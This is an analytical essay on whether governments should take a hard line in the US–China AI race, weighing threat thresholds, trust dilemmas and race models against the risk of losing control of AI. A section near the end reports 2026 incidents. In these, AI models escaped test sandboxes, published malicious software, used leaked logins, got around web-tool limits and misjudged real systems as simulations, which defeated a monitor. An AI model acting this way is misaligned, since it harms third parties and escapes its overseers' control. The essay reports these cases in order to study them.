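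Hawks also can't make L as large as they like. *The evolution of error* (2013), by Dominic Johnson, Daniel Blumstein and colleagues, has a table of earlier work that used this logic. It begins with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should assume God exists because wrongly denying it would do them so much harm. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and a government would have to take a hard line against every country that might conceivably betray it, including its closest allies. Evidence about China would make no difference. A useful case for suspicion needs a harm that is very large but finite, so that enough good evidence could still change the decision.

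### Intentions that nobody can verify

A threshold of 4.8 percent requires great confidence in the rival, and one school of international relations, offensive realism, holds that states can never have it. *The evolution of offensive realism*, by Johnson and Thayer, sets out the five assumptions behind political scientist John Mearsheimer's version of the theory: no authority stands above states, great powers always have some ability to attack each other, states can never be certain of each other's intentions, their main goal is survival, and they act rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that great powers will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get. None of the assumptions requires a hostile rival, so two countries that want only to survive could still end up in a contest.

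Sebastian Rosato, of the University of Notre Dame, defended in detail the assumption that states cannot be sure of one another's intentions in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014). He applied it to America and China in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, he argues, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie if pressed. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, which he finds unreliable. A shared ideology is a poor guide, he argues, because Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Weapons are a poor guide too, because states could not tell defensive arms from offensive ones at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Even a government that learned a rival's present intentions would not know its future ones, because new leaders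 take office and new technology can change what the old leaders want.

Uncertainty about a rival's intentions is a weak argument for suspicion by itself. A government that can't be certain a rival is peaceful may still be 90 percent sure, which would be far more confidence than it needed if wrongly trusting the rival and wrongly distrusting it did equal harm. With a threshold of 4.8 percent, however, it needs to be more than 95 percent sure before signing. If Rosato is right, governments will seldom have grounds for that much confidence in another great power. High stakes and hidden intentions therefore make a much stronger case for suspicion together than either does alone.

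Several scholars, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd in *Correspondence* (2015), disputed Rosato's view. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the main alternative, which is that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be believable but not so much that it is too risky to make. Suppose American officials see a 30 percent chance that China is hostile, and China then opens a secret data center to inspectors. If 90 percent of peaceful rivals would do this but only 10 percent of hostile ones, the chance of hostility drops to 4.5 percent, just below the threshold. If half of all hostile rivals would do it as a trick, the chance drops only to 19 percent. Reassurance about AI therefore depends on whether anyone can design a gesture that is hard to fake.

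Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's mathematical model of such gestures in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. That counts against the bleakest reading of offensive realism, in which reassurance never works. But experimental subjects lose very little if they trust the wrong person, and the hawks' argument is about cases in which a country could lose everything.

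Rosato has since written a book about great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. According to the publisher's summary, he found that they all mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Yet the two superpowers made deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals in those years. Mistrust doesn't rule out an agreement if neither side could gain much by cheating on it.

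### An instinct for false alarms

Error management theory derives the same formula from biology. Haselton and Nettle describe an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass, where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. Moving away from a stick wastes 1 unit of energy, while letting a venomous snake come close could do 50 times as much harm. They calculate that the animal should treat the object as a snake even when what it sees fits a stick more than five times as well as a snake. Because sticks are so much more common, the animal is then fleeing from objects that have only about a 2 percent chance of being snakes, which matches C / (C + L) for harms of 1 and 50.

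According to the theory, natural selection favors animals that lean toward the less harmful mistake, which can mean too little fear as well as too much. If snakes were rare and a bite did no more harm than a wasted step, an animal would do better to ignore most of them. Overconfidence can likewise benefit people when a failed attempt does little harm and a missed opportunity does a lot. This would explain why Kahneman and Renshon found both suspicion of others and inflated confidence in oneself, which seem an odd pair if they are viewed only as errors.

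The theory can blur the difference between a false belief and a cautious choice, which matters for governments. Haselton and Nettle use "belief" to mean behaving or reasoning as if something were true, so an animal that thinks the stick is a snake and one that is merely taking no chances count as having the same belief. Johnson and colleagues separate the two and call the cautious choice a "cautious-action policy". Such a policy produces equally safe behavior without a false belief, which raises the question of why evolution would produce false beliefs at all. They answer that brains struggle to keep track of how likely and how harmful different outcomes are, and that a built-in bias may be faster, less demanding to run and easier to evolve.

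If evolution favored biased estimates of danger because they took less calculation than accurate ones, that reason doesn't apply to a government that can do the calculation. An animal in the grass has a fraction of a second to react, while a government considering an AI agreement has months and employs people to work out probabilities. It can keep its estimate accurate and put all its caution into its threshold for acting.

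Johnson and colleagues list the intentions of rival states among the theory's applications. They cite 1998 work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In their summary, overestimating the chance of aggression and arming in response is a better mistake for a state than assuming that others are harmless and risking an attack. They also warn that when two parties are both biased, each may compensate for the other's bias by leaning further. Their example is courtship, but two governments that each allowed for the other's suspicion could do the same.

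*Bad World* (Johnson and Tierney, 2019) later examined whether governments inflate threats as a form of insurance. It argues that if leaders were doing this on purpose, the archives should contain records of the choice, and that little or no such evidence has turned up. Johnson and Tierney think a better explanation is the negativity bias, people's tendency to react more strongly to bad information than to good. Like Kahneman and Renshon, they doubt that a bias which helped our ancestors is set at the right level for world politics. The lack of archival evidence is a serious problem for anyone who claims that hawkish governments have been following the formula all along, but it has no bearing on whether they should follow it.

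### Britain and Hitler

The best-known historical argument for a suspicious instinct concerns Britain in the 1930s. In *Strategic Instincts*, Dominic Johnson argues that biases usually blamed for disasters can help states succeed. One of his main examples is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character or intentions and overlook their circumstances. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain avoided this error by attributing Hitler's conduct to Germany's circumstances, especially its resentment of the Treaty of Versailles, and he kept giving Hitler the benefit of the doubt as evidence of other motives grew. Winston Churchill attributed the same conduct to Hitler's aggressive aims. According to Max Beilby's review in Darwinian Business, *Strategic Instincts, by Dominic Johnson* (2021), Johnson concludes that Britain could have confronted Hitler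 earlier and more effectively if more Western politicians had made the error.

The case shows how terrible a missed threat can be, but it is weaker evidence that bias helps. Churchill judged Hitler's character correctly, so his judgment wasn't an error. To show that the bias is useful, Johnson would also have to count the times it led to needless confrontation and compare the harm. He accepts that there were some. *Leveraging evolved instincts* (Blumstein, 2021), a favorable review by one of Johnson's past co-authors, notes that the book cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of the same bias causing mistakes.

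Historians also disagree about what Chamberlain's government believed. Johnson and Tierney acknowledge that some think it saw the danger and was buying time to rearm. British officials feared German bombers and overestimated the damage from air raids by a factor of 25. Officials who expected London to be destroyed had a strong reason to avoid war, so one of history's most famous missed threats may have resulted partly from an exaggerated one. Pischedda, in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, accepts that Britain was trying to buy time but finds that Germany extended its military lead in the meantime. He suggests that British leaders concentrated on their own rearmament and paid too little attention to Germany's.

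A government could make the same mistake with AI. It might sign a temporary limit to catch up in some respect, such as inspection methods, and find that a rival has used the time better. The fault would lie in its estimate of the rival's progress, which it could get wrong without trusting the rival at all.

### How AI hawks make the argument

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligent AI at OpenAI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is an early and unusually clear version of the insurance argument.

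Aschenbrenner illustrates the size of L with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and even a few months might be enough. The leading country might even be able to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

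He also expects the harm to last, because a dictator with an obedient robot army, unlike past dictators, would not have to worry about coups and uprisings and could stay in power indefinitely. In his view, a country that fell months behind could be "permanently left behind". He thought the chance to prevent this was slipping away. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and that the failure to protect them would soon be "irreversible".

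Aschenbrenner is much less sure about China's intentions, but he still leans toward suspicion. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", he writes, and he allows that the party might behave responsibly even if it had superintelligence. He then gives reasons to fear otherwise, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, and warns that if America and its allies lose the race, "we risk it all". He treats China's AI efforts the same way. He acknowledges that its government might be incompetent or smother AI with regulation, but he wants Americans to "operate under the assumption" that it will make an all-out attempt.

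Aschenbrenner's premises also explain why he calls a safety treaty "fanciful". Nuclear arms control could survive some cheating in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have overturned the balance. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country with a secret program could win outright. The argument therefore depends on how much a short lead is worth. The Gulf War is good evidence about a lead of two or three decades, but the claim about months relies on a forecast of how quickly superintelligence would produce new weapons, and he mentions "many frictions" that could slow it down.

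Later hawks have put more weight on China's hostility. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies and supply chains rather than coexistence (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). If he is right, the government doesn't need a low threshold, because a hard line would make sense even if both mistakes did equal harm. But his claim needs much more evidence than Aschenbrenner's. Chhabra points to a Chinese strategy of becoming independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries dependent on Chinese products. He also cites a 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping conceded that China lacked key technologies and told officials to "face up to the gap". Both are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but weaker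 evidence that it would break an agreement, since a country in a trust dilemma would also try to lead while its rival was racing.

*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, sets out two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. In the other, Washington fails to act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

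The paper's premises about a rival's lead are milder versions of Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough "to alter the balance of power among nations". It argues that a lead in AI would widen into a lead in every technology that matters for national security, because advanced models speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that AI will end authoritarian rulers' dependence on human enforcers, which has always limited how much repression those rulers could carry out.

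But the company rejects an idea that gave the 2024 argument much of its force. It warns that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests "a finish line", and it describes a continuing contest instead. A country that falls behind in such a contest can still recover. In Anthropic's bad scenario, the United States suffers more hacking and loses foreign markets and influence, but nobody conquers it. If that is the harm to be insured against, L might be 20 instead of 100, and the threshold would be 20 percent. The paper can also be used to support a lower threshold, because the company expects an advantage in computing power to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself".

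With a higher threshold, the argument depends more on evidence about China, and Anthropic supplies a good deal of it. It describes AI surveillance in Xinjiang, the hacking of foreign companies and governments, and the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI. The hacking is the most relevant to an agreement between states, because it involves secret action against other countries. The surveillance is better evidence of what life would be like under Chinese domination, so it belongs in L. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner also argue that a large American lead would leave more room for safety.

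### Counting the same danger twice

A low threshold justifies acting on a small probability, but never reporting a larger one. An official who pads the estimate "to be safe" counts the danger twice, like the analyst in the earlier example. If being cheated would do 100 units of harm and refusing to sign would do 5, a government that faces a 2 percent chance of cheating should sign. But if the official reports 10 percent, the minister will refuse, even though refusing has more than twice the expected harm of signing.

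The official has in effect changed the stakes. Moving from 2 to 10 percent multiplies the odds of cheating by about 5.4, which has the same effect on the decision as raising L from 100 to about 544. Because nobody proposed the higher L openly, nobody had to defend it, though the minister might have agreed to it.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cancer risk from pollutants. The agency's scientists made a cautious assumption at each step, for example that factories ran at full capacity and that people never left the most polluted spot. Its leaders usually saw a "plausible upper bound" rather than the most likely figure, and then decided how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists only to estimate the risk, and politicians to decide how much of it to accept.

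Small exaggerations add up quickly. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. Many warnings about AI have this structure. For a rival to dominate the world with superintelligence, it has to make an all-out attempt, succeed, get there first, gain a decisive advantage and then choose to use it. If each step has a 40 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 1 percent. If five analysts each estimate one step and put it at 80 percent instead of 40, the overall chance becomes 33 percent. None of their estimates is outrageous on its own, but together they move the total from well below the threshold to far above it.

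Overestimating risks as a precaution can make a country less safe. Nichols and Zeckhauser found that agencies exaggerated some risks more than others, so money and attention went to the wrong ones. A government that inflated its estimates of Chinese cheating, but not its estimates of AI accidents, would misdirect its effort in the same way.

According to error management theory, evolution may have given leaders an inflated sense of other people's hostility. If so, their first impressions already contain a safety margin, and a leader who applies a threshold of 4.8 percent to them unintentionally counts the danger twice. Stronger evidence for this inherited bias therefore gives a cautious government more reason to correct its estimates before using the formula.

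Some high estimates, however, are not padded. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, answered critics of the environmental agencies by urging the agencies not to abandon prudence hastily, and one kind of prudence does belong in an estimate. Suppose satellite images and intercepted messages point to a 2 percent chance of cheating if they are genuine. There is also a 10 percent chance that the rival staged them, in which case cheating is 80 percent likely. The correct estimate is then 9.8 percent, and an official who reports 10 has counted the danger only once. On paper, this looks the same as the padded figure. The minister can tell them apart by asking each official why the estimate is 8 points above 2 percent. One will cite the chance that the evidence is fake, and the other will cite how terrible it would be to be wrong.

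## The case that misalignment risk removes the justification

The insurance argument works best when a hard line does little harm and the government can drop it later if it proves unnecessary. Critics answer that a hard line could fuel an AI race that ends in loss of control no matter who is ahead, so acting on a false alarm could be as irreversible as missing a real threat.

Suppose again that domination by a rival would do 100 units of harm and that a hard line does 5 units of harm whatever the rival intends, so the action threshold is 5 percent. If the resulting race also has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and loss of control would do 100 units of harm as well, the hard line does 15 units of harm on average and the threshold rises to 15 percent. If loss of control would instead be ten times as bad as domination, the hard line does 105 units of harm on average, more than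 domination itself would do. But a rival that cheats could also lose control of its AI. If it has the same 10 percent chance of doing so, trusting a rival that cheats does 190 units of harm on average, and the threshold is about 55 percent.

Misalignment therefore raises the threshold by an amount that depends on how likely a race is to end in loss of control and how much restraint would reduce that danger.

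### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest version of the critics' case. The title refers to proposals that the United States build superintelligence in a crash program like the one that produced the atomic bomb. These proposals assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what is at stake, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous.

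According to this argument, AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost everything.

A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would not need to race either. America might hide the project, but its data centers and electricity use would be hard to conceal, and secrets from even the original Manhattan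 Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, which would mean the race was so close that neither country had time to spare for safety.

If the project survives all this, its builders still have to control the AI. The assumption of a decisive advantage weakens the case for racing most here, because it implies that loss of control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could overwhelm every other army could also overwhelm the army of the country that built it. And a lead would be decisive only if AI were improving extremely fast, for example because AI systems had taken over AI research. Developers would then have very little time to test each new system, and methods that controlled one system might fail on a far more capable successor. A race would make this worse by drawing people and computing power away from research on control.

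Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage should also expect a higher risk of losing control of it, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their claim is plausible but not conclusive. If AI can do decades of weapons research in a few years, it might speed up research on control as well, so the argument needs a reason to think that control research would fall behind.

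Even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would give enormous power to the few people who gave it orders. They would have the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

The argument is aimed at hawks who expect a decisive advantage, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. It has less force against those who expect a long contest with no endpoint, as Anthropic did in its May 2026 policy paper. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of keeping a general lead in technology, so a government could accept their whole argument and still restrict chip sales to China.

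### When racing is still the better gamble

A country may still have reason to join a dangerous race, as Katzke and Futerman's own example shows. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, because China would either dominate the United States or lose control of its system. Leaders who care only about national survival will then race, even though they are also gambling with everyone else's survival.

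This comparison assumes that America is sure to win the race. Suppose it has a 15 percent chance of losing the race if it avoids losing control. Its chance of both keeping control and winning is then 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent, so its total risk is 23.5 percent, compared with 20 percent if it holds back. Holding back is safer whenever the chance of losing the race is above about 11 percent.

American restraint can also change what China does. If an agreement with inspections cut China's chance of building superintelligence from 20 percent to 8, restraint would be safer than even a race America was certain to win. But if restraint encouraged China to try harder and doubled its chance to 40 percent, racing would again be safer.

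| Assumptions | Risk if America races | Risk if America holds back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 10% | 20% | Race |
| **America might lose the race** | 23.5% | 20% | Hold back |
| **America is sure to win, but an agreement restrains China** | 10% | 8% | Hold back |
| **America might lose the race, and restraint encourages China** | 23.5% | 40% | Race |

In all four rows, loss of control is counted as no worse than Chinese domination. Many people would reject that assumption. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporize the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

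Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it built. In the original example, holding back would then carry a 2 percent chance of loss of control and an 18 percent chance of domination, while racing would carry a 10 percent chance of loss of control. Holding back is better for anyone who thinks loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Katzke and Futerman do not rely on such a judgment, because they want an argument that would persuade a purely selfish government.

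### How much trust restraint needs

Hawks often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both then race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead. A country that raced while its rival held back would still risk war, loss of control and a coup at home, so it would race only if it expected its rival to.

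Unfortunately, the payoff table printed in their paper describes neither game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, which fits a trust dilemma. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets 2, and the country that races gets 0. Holding back then pays more whatever the rival does (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), and neither side needs to trust the other at all. The 2 and the 0 are probably the wrong way round. Swapping them gives a proper trust dilemma, with the country's payoff first in each cell and the rival's second:

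| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The country races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Given the payoffs in this table, a country should hold back if its rival holds back (10 versus 2) and race if its rival races (1 versus 0). If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

If the rival holds back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or t + 1. Holding back is therefore better when 10t > t + 1, which means t > 1/9, or about 11 percent. A country that is 88 percent sure its rival is racing would still do better by holding back.

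That threshold is low because of the payoffs in the table. One way to interpret them is to assume that countries care only about survival and value certain survival at 10. A country that races alone wins but loses control of its AI with probability q. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the winner loses control with the same probability. A country that holds back while its rival races does not survive as an independent state. The payoffs are then 10 for mutual restraint, 10(1 − q) for racing alone, 5(1 − q) for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Setting q at 80 percent gives the table's values of 10, 2, 1 and 0.

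So the corrected table fits a world in which building superintelligence in a race ends in loss of control four times out of five. Katzke and Futerman did not derive their numbers this way, and other stories could produce the same payoffs. But the calculation can be repeated for lower risks. The trust needed works out to (1 − q)/(1 + q):

| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed to hold back | Chance of the rival racing that justifies racing |
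|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 100% | Any |
| **5%** | 90% | Above 10% |
| **10%** | 82% | Above 18% |
| **15%** | 74% | Above 26% |
| **50%** | 33% | Above 67% |
| **80%** | 11% | Above 89% |

If there were no danger of losing control of AI, a country should hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. With a 10 percent danger, it should race only if it sees more than an 18 percent chance that its rival will. Loss of control has to be very likely before a country should hold back despite strong suspicions that its rival will race.

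The result also depends on how much leaders want to win. Suppose they valued safely dominating the world at 12 and mutual restraint at 10. With a 10 percent chance of losing control, racing alone would be worth 10.8 on average, still more than 10, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. It would become a trust dilemma again only if the chance of losing control exceeded about 17 percent.

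Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect inspections could still support an agreement, because once racing carries some risk, neither government needs to be certain that the other will comply. But they go too far in suggesting that two governments might only need to show each other that they are rational. Racing is also rational for a country that expects its rival to race, so two perfectly rational governments could get stuck in a race that neither wants.

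### How competition erodes safety

Competition can raise the chance of losing control, which has been treated as fixed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race in which each team has an AI-building capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

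A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

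| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, as do more teams in most cases and, surprisingly, more information about capabilities. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and at these values the extra risk isn't worth taking. Once they know where they stand, a leader with a small lead has to cut corners to keep it. At full enmity, with everyone's capability known, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

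This gives hawks a reason to be careful about overestimating a rival's strength. The model doesn't include mistaken beliefs, but a leader that followed the same rule and mistook a lead of 0.8 for one of 0.3 would raise the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 70 percent through that error alone. Better intelligence would help this leader, but it would do harm if it showed a leader that its lead was smaller than it had thought. This result concerns knowledge of capability, so it doesn't count against inspections that check only whether a rival is keeping to a limit.

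The model can't show whether a country should race, because it requires every team to race. It also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival.

### When self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) removes both restrictions. It lets two countries choose between racing and pausing, and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. A country that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses takes every precaution and has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Catastrophe is worth −C to both countries, so if C is 3, catastrophe is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

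Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck has little effect on who wins. By the paper's formulas, each country races whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage over the loser were only 70 percent as large, these two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the role of luck would lower them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would do less to help a country win.

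The model also has an outcome close to what American hawks fear. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both took equal care. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that country pauses and the weaker one races, which raises the weaker country's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. The leader pauses despite knowing this, because joining the race would add to the risk of catastrophe. The weaker country races because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. So a country that is ahead and afraid of losing control may have less reason to race than a country that is behind.

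Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their formulas somebody always builds superintelligence eventually. If two equally capable countries both pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of losing everything to the other. The model therefore compares a careful race with a reckless one, and it may understate how much a lasting halt would appeal to leaders who mainly fear defeat. The paper also describes its luck parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the parameter only makes the winner harder to predict.

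They also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. By May 2024, 11 countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes. In an October 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

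This is good evidence about researchers and the public but weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to agree to a pause. The government actions they describe mostly came before President Trump's second term, and his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, according to Rendall and colleagues. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter and wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

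### The triple risk

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They name three ways a race could end badly for the United States: the country could lose, the race could set off a war, or humanity could lose control of AI.

Their account of the war risk depends less on one side gaining a decisive advantage than Katzke and Futerman's does. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. Fear of falling behind could lead a weaker country to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

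They doubt, however, that a nuclear power would attack another's data centers over what looks like harmless activity, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman, who assume that both governments understand the stakes.

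Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes loss of control more likely because developers have less time, keep more secrets and find it harder to work with the other country on safety. If several countries or companies disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one can decide for everybody. Their paper gives no figure for how much these effects add to the risk, and it doesn't show that racing is more dangerous than falling behind a country that races anyway. They avoid much of that problem by arguing that China does not appear to be racing. If they are wrong, the two dangers still need to be compared, as in the earlier example.

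### What the incidents of 2026 show

The most concrete evidence about control in 2026 came from accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and it later found a fourth.

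In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of these incidents. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, which was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model published malicious software in the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

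The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures but now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

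Some of the findings are reassuring. The models did not pursue a goal beyond the exercise, work with other AI agents or hide what they had done, and some tried to stop. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 episode as a simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem, and one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

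Mythos 5 also misbehaved in outside tests. It took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were switched off.

Milder problems also turned up in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic found minimal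 real-world harm and considered these actions much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

All these models were pursuing their assigned tasks too aggressively. Theories of loss of control are more about AI with aims of its own, and there is some evidence of that too. Anthropic has published case studies of models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human coworker. It has also reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior on its earlier blackmail tests.

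The incidents show that leading developers can't yet reliably keep their models within set limits, or predict when the models will exceed them. They are much weaker evidence about irreversible loss of control, because people could still stop and correct the models. They also don't show that competition with China caused the failures. Configuration mistakes can happen without a race, although a company in a hurry will probably make more of them. Anthropic responded in September by supporting a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", citing the need for more safety research. In May, it had called for tighter chip controls to preserve an American lead.

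### How far experts' estimates differ

At the low end, Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 called the chance of catastrophic outcomes "very low but not negligible", according to the news site SOFX. Much of that confidence came from earlier models' good record in wide use. The fourth break-in that Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January, in a test of an early version of Opus 4.6. That version is not the released product, but the case shows that a model's record can look clean because nobody has found the incident yet.

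Other researchers are far more worried. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10 percent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). More than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

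Larger surveys show how widely opinions vary. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of human extinction are often around 5 percent. But in a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent for their model as a compromise among such figures. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of researchers in the same survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

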